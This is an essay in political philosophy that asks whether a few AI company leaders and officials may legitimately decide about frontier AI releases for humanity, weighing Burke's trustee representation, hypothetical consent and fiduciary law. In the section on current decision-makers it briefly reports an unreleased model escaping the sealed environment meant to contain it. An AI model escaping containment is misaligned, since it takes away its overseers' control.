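# Trustee representation and hypothetical consent as grounds for AI decisions made by a few people

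## The claim that a few people may decide about AI for everyone

A few company leaders and government officials make decisions that affect everyone else about whether to build the most capable AI systems, who gets access to them and how much the systems may do on their own. One defence of these decision-makers joins two ideas from political philosophy. Trustee representation, which Edmund Burke defended in the eighteenth century, is the idea that representatives should use their own judgment to serve people's interests rather than follow their instructions. Hypothetical consent is agreement that people have not given but would give under stated conditions, for instance if they knew all the relevant facts. On the combined view, leaders without a public mandate can still decide legitimately, provided they do what humanity would agree to if it were informed. The rival view is that such decisions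 are legitimate only if people have actually authorised them.

### Who makes the decisions today

The decisions at issue are whether to train a new system, release it, or pause, and whether to give an AI system authority over matters that people now settle themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a new model's test results, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and recommends a course. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision, which includes accepting the remaining risk. Company leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and may act without waiting for the group. The board can reverse a decision. The framework covers "severe" harms, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.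 In May, OpenAI (2026) published a newer document on how its practices fit the law, which keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

Astra is a recent case in which OpenAI both set a threshold for halting development and judged when a model had reached it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model at that level and set out stronger safeguards for the release.

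Decisions to stop have also come from inside AI companies. OpenAI paused frontier training (the training of its most advanced models) in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped the sealed environment meant to hold it, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In late September it announced another pause and published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards for success). Several senior managers would review the document and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. This would spread the power to decide among more people, but they would all still be managers of the company.

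In November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. One proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some insiders thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which suggests they think executives have the final say. In the same month, AI leaders quarrelled publicly over whether people should hand decisions over to AI systems, as Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026).

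Officials hold the other part of this power. They can require tests, forbid a release or decide to leave the choice to the companies. As of November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, which left the companies and their leaders largely to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Some laws do apply, and in its May 2026 document OpenAI ties its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and to a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Officials in California and the European Union have a mandate that chief executives lack, but it comes from Californians or Europeans, who are a minority of the people a dangerous system could harm.

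### A duty to humanity, claimed and disowned

OpenAI has made the trustee claim itself. In its Charter, the statement of principles behind its mission, it wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary holds power over another's affairs and owes that person loyalty and care, as a guardian does to a child or a fund manager to pensioners. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

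OpenAI also took on some of the burdens of a fiduciary. It promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, and to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. It also promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

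Still, the Charter names nobody who could sue on humanity's behalf, as a pensioner can sue a disloyal fund manager. OpenAI also wrote only of a duty to benefit people, not of what they would agree to, and a duty to benefit someone does not include the right to decide for them. For example, a neighbour who wishes your children well may not choose their school. Hypothetical consent is meant to supply this right, on the grounds that the people affected would agree to the leader's decision if they were informed.

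The same leaders have also rejected this role. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), preferred a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way to one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. He wrote that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and egalitarian principles, and "not just" from AI labs. The word "just" implies that the labs would still have a share in these decisions, and Altman did not say how large. OpenAI has since urged governments, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, to set up democratic governance of frontier AI without delay. Elsewhere, it undertook to argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

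Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was blunter when Anderson Cooper asked him who had elected him and Altman, in a television interview that aired in November 2025. "No one. Honestly, no one," he replied (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gave that as one reason he supported regulation. A year later, in his reply to the reports about handing power to AI, he wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He was writing about rule by machines, but the principle is general, and someone who holds it cannot defend a company's decision merely by pointing out that it turned out well.

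People who admit that nobody elected them can go on deciding without contradicting themselves, just as a caretaker can do a job while believing that someone else ought to hold it. Caretakers should be judged by whether they help the proper holder take over and then step down.

Emilio Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, is more suspicious of such disclaimers. He made a close reading of two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about a thousand words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about ten thousand), using critical discourse analysis, a method that examines how choices of wording build up a picture of the world and of who has standing in it. He found the same four moves in both:

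- The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then plays it. Amodei objects to AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, and goes on to forecast the end of most cancers and a doubled human lifespan.
- AGI appears as the next stage of history, and not as the result of choices by particular firms and investors.
- The writer admits risks, but the admission does not change the forecast. Altman's main concession takes one sentence.
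- The firm becomes indispensable to the good future without appearing as a business. One device is a "we" that slides from humanity to the company and back.

That last device bears most directly on the trustee claim, because a trustee who says "we" for both parties hides the question of whether the other party agreed. Barkett adds that both essays present the poor and the sick of the developing world as beneficiaries and never as people with a say in what to build. He does not accuse either man of bad faith. He thinks these companies' position pushes whoever leads them to write this way, though he grants that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity between the essays.

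Barkett bases a claim about position on only two essays, and he had no comparable firm without the pattern to compare them with. His reading of the texts is also open to dispute. Amodei lists five factors that limit how fast AI could speed up progress, including the pace of physical experiments and the need for data. Barkett concedes that this is real analysis but reads it as a way of making the forecasts look calculated. He acknowledges that he has no evidence about readers, so the study cannot show that the essays persuaded anyone. Both essays also predate Amodei's "No one" and Altman's 2026 principles. For those later statements, the study at most raises the question of whether the disclaimer changes anything the speaker then does.

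### The release case

A hypothetical company has finished training a very capable AI system. Its leader puts the chance that the system kills everyone at 20% if the company releases it now, and at 10% if the company waits ten years while researchers work on safety. The leader has consulted nobody outside the company.

Waiting ten years halves the risk, from 20% to 10%. With about eight billion people alive, that means 800 million fewer expected deaths. But any cures and wealth the system would bring would also arrive ten years later, too late for many people now living. A healthy man of thirty and a woman of eighty with cancer could therefore accept the same risk estimates and still disagree about whether to wait.

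Legitimacy is the moral permission to make and carry out a decision for others, which is a separate question from which option has the better expected results. The leader might pick the best option and still have had no right to choose it, just as a parliament can be within its rights when it chooses badly. Authority goes further than legitimacy. It is the moral power to place others under a duty to comply. An official who orders the company to wait needs authority, because the order is worth little unless the company has a duty to obey. The company's leader doesn't need it, since a release puts the whole world at risk whether or not anyone complies. The defence therefore looks modest because it has to establish only permission, but that permission covers a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

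Nobody outside the company has expressed a wish about this system, so the leader cannot be a delegate, meaning a representative who carries out the expressed wishes of the people represented. The leader can at best be a trustee. Actual consent is missing for the same reason. People give it expressly, by a vote or a signature, or tacitly, through conduct, as a diner who orders a meal agrees to pay for it. It would be strange to treat a subscription to the company's products as tacit consent, and doing so would not cover people who have never subscribed. The leader can therefore appeal only to hypothetical consent.

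### The argument in five steps

Let X stand for the option the leader chooses. The defence then runs:

1. Some decision is unavoidable, since to release, to delay and to do nothing are all decisions.
2. Informed people would agree to X.
3. The leader can tell that they would.
4. The leader chooses X for that reason.
5. So the leader decides legitimately.

This form of argument does not favour caution. Two leaders with identical estimates can use it to defend different choices, one to release now and the other to wait ten years, and each can claim that humanity would agree if informed. Unless people would accept either option, at least one of them is wrong.

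The doubt about step 1 is practical. The leader has to do something, but that does not mean the leader must settle the whole matter alone. The company could publish its two estimates, take them to a government, or hold the system back while a public body decides. Step 1 supports a decision by the leader alone only if there is no time for these options or a rival would release a similar system in the meantime.

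The doubt about step 2 is partly about facts and partly about what "informed" means. People who know the same things may still disagree, as the man of thirty and the woman of eighty might, and then there is no single answer to what informed people would agree to. Somebody also has to choose how to idealise real people (with more information, more impartiality or better reasoning) before asking what they would accept. Only large changes might end the disagreement, and the people who then agreed would no longer be much like the people who bear the risk.

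The doubt about step 3 is whether the leader can know the answer. Even if there is a single answer, the leader must work out how billions of strangers would respond to information they have never seen, and a leader who gets it right by luck has not met the condition.

Step 4 is about motive, which matters because a trustee acts for the sake of the people represented. A leader whose company earns money from a release has a financial reason to conclude that people would want it, and may sincerely believe that they would. But a leader who releases the system for profit has not acted as the public's trustee, even if the public happens to be willing to agree to the release.

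The doubt about step 5 is moral, and it remains even if the earlier steps are true. The conclusion depends on an unstated premise that someone who acts on what people would agree to, because they would agree to it, has permission to decide for them. People who insist on actual authorisation reject this premise. If someone takes your car without asking, you may reasonably object even if you would have lent it to them. Surveys of informed citizens, or a leader with no shares in the company, could ease the doubts about steps 2 to 4, but neither would satisfy these critics, who object that the leader did not ask.

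## Burke's case for representatives who follow their own judgment

### The Bristol speech

On 3 November 1774 the port of Bristol elected Edmund Burke, an Irish-born politician and writer, as one of its two members of the House of Commons. He had previously sat for Wendover, a borough whose voters were all tenants of one lord and voted as their landlord told them. Bristol had about 5,000 voters, the third-largest electorate in the kingdom, and many of them followed politics closely because the city lived by colonial trade (Underdown, *Bristol and Burke*, 1961). Some had tried, without success, to instruct their previous members to vote for parliamentary reform. When the poll closed, Henry Cruger, the merchant who had won the other seat, told the crowd that such instructions ought to bind a member. Burke disagreed in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which became the classic statement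 of trustee representation.

Burke began by saying that a representative should keep in the closest contact with his constituents and talk to them without reserve. The representative should give great weight to their wishes, respect their opinions and attend constantly to their business. He should give up his rest and pleasures for theirs, and always put their interest before his own.

"Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment," Burke told his constituents, adding that a member who sacrificed it to their opinion would betray them. He saw his judgment as part of the service he owed them, in the way that a doctor owes a patient a diagnosis and not just agreement. But he believed this judgment was a trust from Providence, rather than from the voters or even the law, and that he was answerable for abusing it.

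Burke conceded that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will ought to prevail over his. But he took government to be a matter of reason and judgment, in which people find the better answer by hearing the arguments. On that view, binding instructions make no sense, because the constituents decide before the discussion has begun, perhaps three hundred miles from the representatives who hear the arguments and deliberate. A representative bound by such instructions is like a juror whose neighbours settled the verdict before the trial.

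Burke also thought that members of Parliament deliberate for one nation with one interest, unlike ambassadors at a congress, who each defend their own country. The member for Bristol therefore had to oppose Bristol if it wanted something that would harm everyone else. Near the end of the *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke added that the nation was itself part of an empire, and that members had to compare all these interests and reconcile them if they could.

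Burke rejected binding instructions, but he said a member ought always to be glad to hear his constituents' opinions and to consider them seriously. The leader in the release case therefore can't cite the Bristol speech to defend consulting nobody outside the company.

### The argument applied to AI

Someone who wanted to apply Burke's reasoning to frontier AI would have four good points:

- The questions are technical. To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a person has to understand the tests and the ways in which they can mislead. Few voters have time for that. Burke thought a representative could judge well only at the centre of government, with the knowledge available there, as Francis Canavan explains in the foreword to Burke's *Miscellaneous Writings* (1990). With AI, much of that knowledge is inside the companies.
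- Some of the information is dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model breaks into computers would help the very people whom the safeguards should stop.
- Events move quickly. When OpenAI paused training in August 2026, there was no time for a vote first, and instructions from a year earlier would have concerned other models.
- Public opinion is unsettled. Many people have never considered how much risk they would accept from AI, and their answers may change once they do. In 1780, in *A Speech of Edmund Burke, Esq. at the Guildhall, in Bristol*, Burke told the voters that he looked to "such opinions as you and I must have five years hence".

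Together these points make a strong case against holding a referendum on each new model, but a much weaker one for letting a company's leader decide. Technical knowledge helps the leader in the release case estimate the two risks, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the lower risk is worth the wait, because that depends largely on what people care about. That judgment is closer to will than to reason, and Burke conceded that the people come first in matters of will.

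The other points also justify less than letting one leader decide. Secrecy is a reason to brief a few elected legislators behind closed doors, as governments do with intelligence. Speed is a reason to let somebody halt a dangerous training run at once, but a choice between release today and release in ten years usually leaves time to consult people. If the public is undecided, one could give it time to decide. In his *Speech on the Reform of the Representation of the Commons in Parliament*, written in 1782 but never delivered, Burke called the multitude foolish when it acts without deliberation, but added that the species, given time, "almost always acts right".

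Burke's appeal to the opinions his constituents would hold in five years is the nearest he came to hypothetical consent, since it makes the representative answerable to views that people do not yet hold. But Bristol's voters could wait five years and see whether he had been right. If the leader in the release case goes ahead, there is a one-in-five chance that nobody will be left to judge the decision.

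### Representing people who never chose you

Most people in eighteenth-century Britain could not vote, and some large towns, including Birmingham, elected no members of Parliament. Defenders of the system said that Parliament represented these people and towns virtually. Burke gave the idea its best-known definition in 1792, in *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland*. Langrishe, a member of the Irish Parliament, had written to Burke about a plan to give some Catholics the vote.

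In the letter, printed in *Burke's Writings and Speeches, Volume the Fourth*, Burke defined virtual representation as acting in the name of people who did not choose you but with whom you share "a communion of interests and a sympathy in feelings and desires." He thought it was often better than elected representation, because people may choose the wrong man but common interests and feelings rarely mislead them. A member for Bristol could represent other ports that had no member, because what was good for Bristol's shipping was good for theirs.

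Ten years earlier, Burke had proposed a way to check whether this worked, which was to compare Cornwall and Wiltshire, which had many members of Parliament, with Yorkshire, which had few. He thought the roads, canals and prisons were no better in Cornwall, and concluded that the members looked after everyone because they were "equally interested in the prosperity of the whole". The check is sensible, but it needs two groups to compare, and a decision that exposes the whole world to the same risk at once leaves no second group.

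Virtual representation failed in Ireland, where Catholics and Protestants were easy to compare. About two million Catholics lived under a Protestant minority of six or seven hundred thousand, and only Protestants could vote. Burke reported that some landlords refused to let land to Catholics because tenants without votes were no use to them at elections. Catholic shopkeepers and publicans also did worse because they could not vote. In the early 1760s the authorities had treated ordinary disturbances in parts of the country as conspiracies against the state. Burke thought this happened because Catholics had no influence over parliamentary candidates, who did not love, respect or fear them.

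Burke therefore added that virtual representation cannot last without "a substratum in the actual", meaning that some members of the group must have real votes. Thousands of Irish Protestants had never talked with a Catholic except a servant or a labourer. If Catholics could vote, candidates would have to deal with them, and the two groups would get to know each other and pay each other some attention. Sympathy depends on such contact, and kindness from the rulers was no substitute for it, since absolute masters who rule mildly are, as he told Langrishe, "masters still".

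Burke was not a democrat, and among Catholics he wanted only those with some property to vote. He thought the poorest and least educated people were the best judges of whether they were being oppressed, but that they should have no say about the cause or the remedy. This division has some appeal for AI, since anyone can tell whether they have lost a job to a system or been cheated by one. But it relies on people being able to complain after the harm, which they could not do in the worst outcome of the release case.

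The American colonists had already found a different weakness. In 1765 Parliament taxed them through the Stamp Act, partly to pay off Britain's war debts, and supporters of the tax answered complaints by saying that Parliament represented Boston virtually, just as it represented Birmingham. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, replied that a member who voted to tax Birmingham also taxed himself and his own voters, whereas a member who voted to tax Boston paid nothing and reduced the tax burden at home. On this view, sharing an interest depends on bearing the same burden and has little to do with goodwill. According to *The Avatars of Virtual Representation* (Pârvu, 2010), Burke concluded that neither the colonists nor the Irish Catholics had virtual representation.

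The political theorist Hanna Pitkin asked what interests would have to be like for Burke's argument to work. In a 1967 book that Pârvu quotes, she wrote that Burke had in mind a few broad and fairly fixed interests, mostly economic, such as the mercantile, the agricultural and the professional. In his view, each place had just one, and it belonged to the place or the trade more than to the people in it, so he could speak of the agricultural interest without asking any particular farmer. If interests are objective in this way, a trustee can discover them by study, without consulting the people he represents.

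Survival is the best candidate for an interest of this kind in AI, because nearly everyone shares it and a leader can know that without a survey. But the release case involves a trade-off between survival and earlier cures and wealth, which the man of thirty and the woman of eighty weigh differently. A leader can learn the options through study, but it is much less clear that study can reveal a single correct way to make the trade-off. Without one, Burke's trustee has no definite interest to serve.

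### Eight kinds of representative

Debates about representation usually treat representatives as either trustees or delegates. In *Representation Rethought* (2009), Andrew Rehfeld argued that this distinction conflates three separate questions: whose good representatives aim at, whose judgment they rely on, and how responsive they are to sanctions such as losing office. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight types of representative. The examples below are invented.

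| Whose good | Whose judgment | Response to sanctions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Their own | Weak | Burke's trustee, or a judge with a post for life |
| Everyone's | Their own | Strong | A regulator whom a minister can dismiss |
| Everyone's | Other people's | Weak | A retiring legislator who adopts a citizens' panel's view of the national good |
| Everyone's | Other people's | Strong | A president who follows national polls to win a second term |
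| One group's | Their own | Weak | A legislator in a safe seat who decides alone what is best for her district |
| One group's | Their own | Strong | A chief executive who does what he thinks best for shareholders, and whom they can remove |
| One group's | Other people's | Weak | An unpaid envoy who carries a village's demands out of loyalty |
| One group's | Other people's | Strong | The textbook delegate, who obeys the district or loses the seat |

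An elected official can fit any of these descriptions, and may move from one to another as an election approaches. An appointed official, such as the head of an AI safety agency, typically aims at the public good and uses her own expert judgment, but she has reason to fear the minister who can dismiss her. A lab leader who says he serves humanity is claiming to be Burke's trustee. He certainly uses his own judgment, but that isn't evidence of whose good he aims at. The old choice between trustee and delegate makes it easy to assume that someone who does the first also aims at the public good.

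A lab leader is also less independent than Burke's trustee, because a board can dismiss him, investors can withhold money and staff can leave for a rival. Who imposes the sanction matters, as well as how strongly he responds to it. Voters who threaten to remove a legislator are the people she represents, whereas the investors who press a lab leader are a tiny part of humanity and may want an early release more than most people do.

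Burke fits well a type of representative that Jane Mansbridge, another theorist of representation, called "gyroscopic", after the spinning wheel that keeps its direction when its mounting moves. As Pârvu summarises her account, voters look for candidates who already have strong convictions about the public good and don't need outside incentives to act on them. Mansbridge later proposed replacing the word "trustee" with a "selection model", which focuses on how voters select and replace such people. Burke asked Bristol to judge him in much this way in 1780. He wanted the voters to forgive particular errors and consider his conduct as a whole, to see whether ambition, greed or laziness had kept him from his duty.

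Some lab leaders may well be what Mansbridge calls gyroscopic, with firm views about AI that they would hold under any pressure. But her model relies on voters choosing representatives for their character, where other models rely on the threat of defeat. The public does not choose the leaders of AI companies, and it cannot replace one whose character it comes to distrust. Founders put themselves in charge, and boards and investors choose their successors, presumably for their ability to build a successful business.

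### Burke's conditions and the people who run AI companies

Close contact is the easiest of Burke's conditions for a lab leader to meet. AI companies hear from their users all the time, but they can learn little from chatbot requests about how much risk people would accept from later systems. A leader could do more by publishing the company's risk estimates and holding hearings on them. Burke set an example by consulting opponents of a bill to reform imprisonment for debt, which he supported and many Bristol traders opposed. He presented the traders' petition against it, asked the government's Solicitor General to consider the petition at once, and urged the city's Recorder, a senior legal officer, to attend the committee. The bill's sponsor also postponed it for a week at Burke's request. Illness and then riots lengthened the delay, and the bill was lost. Burke bitterly regretted the loss,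 to which his consultation had contributed.

Putting other people's interests first is harder. Burke complained that the old debt law let a creditor decide how long his debtor stayed in prison, which made creditors judges in their own cause. A leader whose company profits from releasing an AI system is in a similar position when he decides how much danger other people should bear. OpenAI recognises the problem in its Charter and promises to minimise conflicts of interest, but that promise does not give the decision to someone without a stake.

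The arguments about deliberation count against lab leaders more than for them. Burke had one of 558 votes in the House of Commons, where his opponents could answer him and outvote him, so his constituents had some protection if his judgment was poor. OpenAI's chief executive does not have to wait even for the company's own advisory group. Legislators, scientists and journalists argue about AI in public. If the companies then decide on their own, one set of people deliberates and another decides, which is the arrangement Burke ridiculed at Bristol.

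The number of representatives also matters because somebody in a large legislature probably shares your opinion even if your own member does not. Robert Weissberg, in a 1978 study that Pârvu discusses, compared a legislature to a random sample. No single person in a sample of 1,500 Americans represents 140,000 others, but the whole sample closely resembles the population of 210 million. The heads of a handful of companies in one industry are too few to reflect the public's range of opinion this way, and nobody picked them at random.

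Lab leaders' strongest argument is that they share interests with the public. If the system in the release case kills everyone, the leader and his family die too. In that respect he resembles a member of Parliament taxing Birmingham more than one taxing Boston. But he stands to gain money and fame from an early release that most people would not share, and someone who has spent years building AI is probably more hopeful about it than his neighbours are. So he has a communion of interests with humanity about avoiding extinction, but a weaker one about how much risk to accept.

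The companies' decisions have no basis in actual representation. A defender might reply that elected governments back the companies, because they could stop a release and choose not to. That gives Americans some influence over an American company, but a farmer in Bangladesh has no vote for anyone who can dismiss the company's leader or overrule him. An American senator could claim to represent her virtually where her interests match those of his own voters, as they do on survival. Where their interests differ, perhaps because she needs cheap medicine sooner, his voters give him no reason to notice her needs.

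### The election of 1780

By the end of his term Burke had gone against many of his Bristol supporters. In 1778 he backed looser restrictions on Irish trade, which the city's merchants thought would ruin them. He also supported the debt bill and helped to ease the penal laws against Catholics. He had not visited the city for four years, Underdown notes, and during the quarrel over Ireland he sent letters instead. At the Guildhall in September 1780 he answered the complaints one by one and was unrepentant. "I did not obey your instructions," he told the voters, adding that he had defended their interest against their opinions. On Irish trade he could point out that Parliament had since given way to the threat of revolt and conceded far more than he had first proposed.

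Burke did so badly on the first day of voting that he withdrew. Canavan comes close to concluding that Bristol punished him for his independence, writing in a note to the Bristol speech that discontent over his votes had made defeat obvious. Underdown puts most of the blame on Burke's failure to work with Cruger or keep up an organisation in the city. The war with America had also ruined some of Burke's main supporters. On Underdown's account, the disputes over policy only put the result beyond doubt. Whichever explanation is right, the voters were able to remove a man who claimed to know their interests better than they did, without first having to prove him wrong.

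Burke's later career makes him an awkward model of accountability. After his defeat at Bristol, his patron Lord Rockingham found him a safe seat at Malton, which he kept until he retired in 1794. For all but six years of a parliamentary career of nearly thirty, he owed his seat to a lord who controlled the borough, much as a chief executive owes his position to a board. His career therefore supports the case for unelected trustees more than that defeat suggests. Even so, he sat among members whom real electorates had chosen, and he never held the power to decide alone.

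### What is left without an election

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that some theorists separate the question of what makes someone a representative from the question of what makes someone a good one. Burke's Bristol speech is about the second question. He did not need to argue that he was entitled to speak for the city, because the sheriffs had just declared him elected. A lab leader who quotes the speech is using an argument about how to act in a position to answer a dispute about whether he may hold it.

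Pitkin's reading of Burke suggests a way around this. She took him to see elections as merely a way to find a natural aristocracy of wise and public-spirited people, so any other method that found them equally well would do. Defenders of lab leaders would then have to show that founding a company, raising money and beating competitors is such a method. It clearly finds able and determined people, but it is hard to see why it would also find those who care most about strangers. Pitkin's reading also fits the Bristol speech better than the letter to Langrishe, where votes give people a hold over their ruler that his wisdom cannot give them. Pârvu notes the irony that Burke played down elections when he spoke to his own voters but insisted on them when he wrote about people who had no vote.

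Burke's argument still offers a standard of conduct when there has been no election. Whoever makes a decision about AI should consult widely, put other people's interests first and think the matter through instead of following a poll. A leader who did this would decide better and give people less to complain about, but it would not give him permission to decide for them.

There may also be room for a temporary trustee. Burke wrote that virtual representation without an actual basis cannot have "a long or sure existence", which leaves open a short and uncertain one. A leader who halts a dangerous training run and hands the matter to a public body within weeks could claim to have stood in for people who had no chance to act. A leader who releases the system could not claim this, because nobody who took over later could undo the release. Burke's own remedy for the Irish Catholics was to extend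 the vote to some of them, and he did not think rule by better-intentioned Protestants could substitute for it.

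## Trustees whom nobody elected

Burke had won an election when he set out how a representative should behave. A lab leader who says the company acts for humanity was not elected to do so and needs another basis for the claim. Some political theorists think people can become representatives without an election, as campaigners do when they speak for the poor. Lawyers have centuries of experience with a different case, in which people such as a child's guardian manage the affairs of someone who never chose them.

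### Claims to speak for others

Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argued that other theorists were wrong to treat representation as a fact that elections produce. He sees it as a claim that somebody makes and other people accept or reject. Members of Parliament make such claims, and so do rock stars and protesters. Saward divides a claim into five parts, which in a lab leader's case might look like this:

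- **Maker:** the person who puts the claim forward, here the leader or the company's press office.
- **Subject:** the supposed representative, here the company.
- **Object:** a picture of the people represented, such as a humanity that wants cures soon and will accept some danger to get them.
- **Referent:** the actual people, all eight billion of them.
- **Audience:** the people whom the maker hopes to convince, who may be employees, investors, legislators or the public.

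The object (the represented as someone portrays them) differs from the referent (the actual people) as a Rembrandt self-portrait differs from Rembrandt. Saward objects to the old choice between trustees and delegates because both seem to know what the represented want or need, when somebody has to portray the represented first. In the release case, a leader who pictures humanity as impatient will think an early release serves it, while one who pictures it as cautious will think a ten-year delay does.

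Audiences can dispute a speaker's portrayal of them. Before the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, and Saward thinks the vote did not support that portrayal. Saward calls this kind of response from an audience "reading back", as when a listener asks, "who are you to tell me what I want?" He also warns that claims to speak for a group can silence its members, because others may then see no need to hear from them.

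He even allows for a claim that a person makes only to himself, as when a teacher privately thinks of himself as representing his students' interests. The leader in the release case may sincerely believe that he acts for humanity, but he has consulted nobody, so his claim is also private, and nobody else has had a chance to reject it.

Publishing the claim would help, but then it matters who accepts it. Employees and investors may be enthusiastic, but Saward's theory does not settle whose acceptance counts, because he meant it mainly to describe how representation works. His shorter essay, *What's going on in representation*, suggests asking what the people spoken for make of the claim and whether they have a chance to make counter-claims. Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes acting for people from portraying them as something. A leader might convince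 the public that it is eager for advanced AI, and so succeed in portraying it that way, yet still have no permission to act for it.

Laura Montanaro addresses more directly whose acceptance counts. Her book *Who Elected Oxfam?* takes its title from a question in *The Economist* about the charity, which presses governments for fairer trade rules on behalf of the world's poor. Montanaro thinks such self-appointed representatives can be democratic, though they often are not. Her test is whether the people whose interests are at stake can authorise the representative and hold it to account by means other than voting, for instance by joining it or publicly disowning it. If rich donors do this and the poor cannot, the representation is skewed.

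Lab leaders do badly on this test, because the investors, staff and customers who can put pressure on them are a small share of the people a release would endanger. Withdrawing support also achieves less than it does with a charity. A donor who stops giving to Oxfam no longer supports what it says, but cancelling an AI subscription leaves a customer in as much danger from the next model as before.

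Unelected representation can still be real. De Wilde, Vik and colleagues, in *How unelected representatives are reshaping democracy*, report that activists such as Greta Thunberg can make citizens feel represented, and that this increases satisfaction with democracy, particularly in marginalised groups. But Thunberg has to persuade governments to act, and they can refuse, whereas a lab leader can release a system without persuading anyone outside the company.

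### What a spokesperson may not give away

*Speaking for Others*, by the philosopher Wendy Salkin (2024), is the fullest account of the duties of unelected spokespeople. Salkin defines an informal political representative as someone whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on public matters, although no formal procedure selected them. In one of her examples, a neighbour goes to a council meeting to make a personal complaint. The councillors make him the street's representative if they take his complaint as the view of the whole street.

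On this view people cannot appoint themselves as representatives, however sincerely they mean to serve, but an audience can give them the role even if they don't want it. If legislators ask a chief executive what humanity needs from AI and rely on his answer, they make him humanity's informal representative in that room, even if he has told them that nobody elected him. The audience may choose badly. Salkin quotes the journalist George Monbiot's complaint that world leaders saw the singer Bono as the representative of the poor and therefore did not invite the poor to speak.

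Her main historical example is Booker T. Washington, the Black educator who addressed an audience of Black and white Southerners in Atlanta in 1895. Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, introduced him as a representative of Black Americans. Washington told the audience that agitating for social equality was "the extremest folly" and pledged his race's patient help to white Southerners. Presidents later sought his advice. W. E. B. Du Bois objected that the country was only too willing to take Washington's modest requests as all that Black Americans wanted.

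Salkin's theory explains what was wrong with this. An audience can make someone a spokesperson, but Salkin holds that only the group can give that person the power to make concessions on its behalf. During the Montgomery bus boycott, Martin Luther King presented the boycotters' requests to the city and the bus company in closed meetings, and led them to think the boycotters would keep to any agreement. *Democracy within, justice without* (Salkin 2021) explains that his authority to commit the boycotters depended on whether they had accepted him as their representative.

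Accepting a one-in-five chance of death on someone's behalf is about as large a concession as one can make, so by Salkin's standard the leader in the release case would need authorisation that he doesn't have. Waiting also gives something up, since the eighty-year-old woman with cancer may lose her chance of a cure. The argument shows that a spokesperson has no power to settle the trade-off for her, but not that waiting is right.

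Salkin also says that informal representatives should consult the people they speak for, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. They must also use their influence to advance the group's cause, but when this conflicts with their duties to the group's members, the duties to members normally come first. Burke asked for much the same consultation, which the leader in the release case has not begun.

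Salkin developed these duties for representatives of oppressed and marginalised groups. Humanity as a whole is not such a group, but it includes many, and her remarks on experts apply to some of them. Where oppressors justified their rule by claiming that a people could not govern itself, she sees a strong presumption against outsiders who speak for that people without deferring to it. An outsider can overcome this presumption only with the group's authorisation and in active conversation with its members. Colonial governments claimed that peoples across much of the world could not govern themselves, so a Californian executive's knowledge of AI would not entitle him to speak for people there.

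One part of Salkin's theory comes close to hypothetical consent. She thinks an audience should treat someone as a group's spokesperson only after concluding, among other things, that the person "has or would have" the group's authorisation. A defender of lab leaders could cite the words "would have". However, Salkin is describing when it is permissible to listen to someone as a representative. A committee that listens to the wrong person can invite someone else later, and it still makes the decision itself.

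### What courts demand of a trustee

The law of fiduciaries looks more promising for lab leaders, because fiduciaries make decisions for other people. A trustee who invests a child's inheritance has discretion over the child's affairs and doesn't take instructions from the child. The law requires fiduciaries to manage those affairs with reasonable skill and attention (the duty of care) and to act for the other person's benefit rather than their own (the duty of loyalty). A careful fund manager who secretly favours his brother's company breaks the duty of loyalty, even if the investment does well.

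In 2025 the UK Supreme Court described loyalty as the obligation that distinguishes a fiduciary. A fiduciary may not profit from the position or enter a situation where his interests conflict with his duty, unless the person he serves gives fully informed consent. The case concerned car dealers who arranged loans for customers while taking commission from the lenders, and the court held that the dealers were not fiduciaries. One Essex Court, the barristers' chambers that acted for one of the winning lenders, explains that a salesman does not become a fiduciary merely because customers trust him or because he promised to recommend the best loan. He must have undertaken to act for them alone.

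A company that has never promised to serve humanity is therefore unlikely to be its fiduciary. It is more like a motorist, who owes other people care but has no discretion over their lives. A motorist may not speed past a school even if he has worked out that the parents would accept the risk. OpenAI is in a different position because its Charter claims a fiduciary duty, but anyone who claims that duty also invites being held to its rules.

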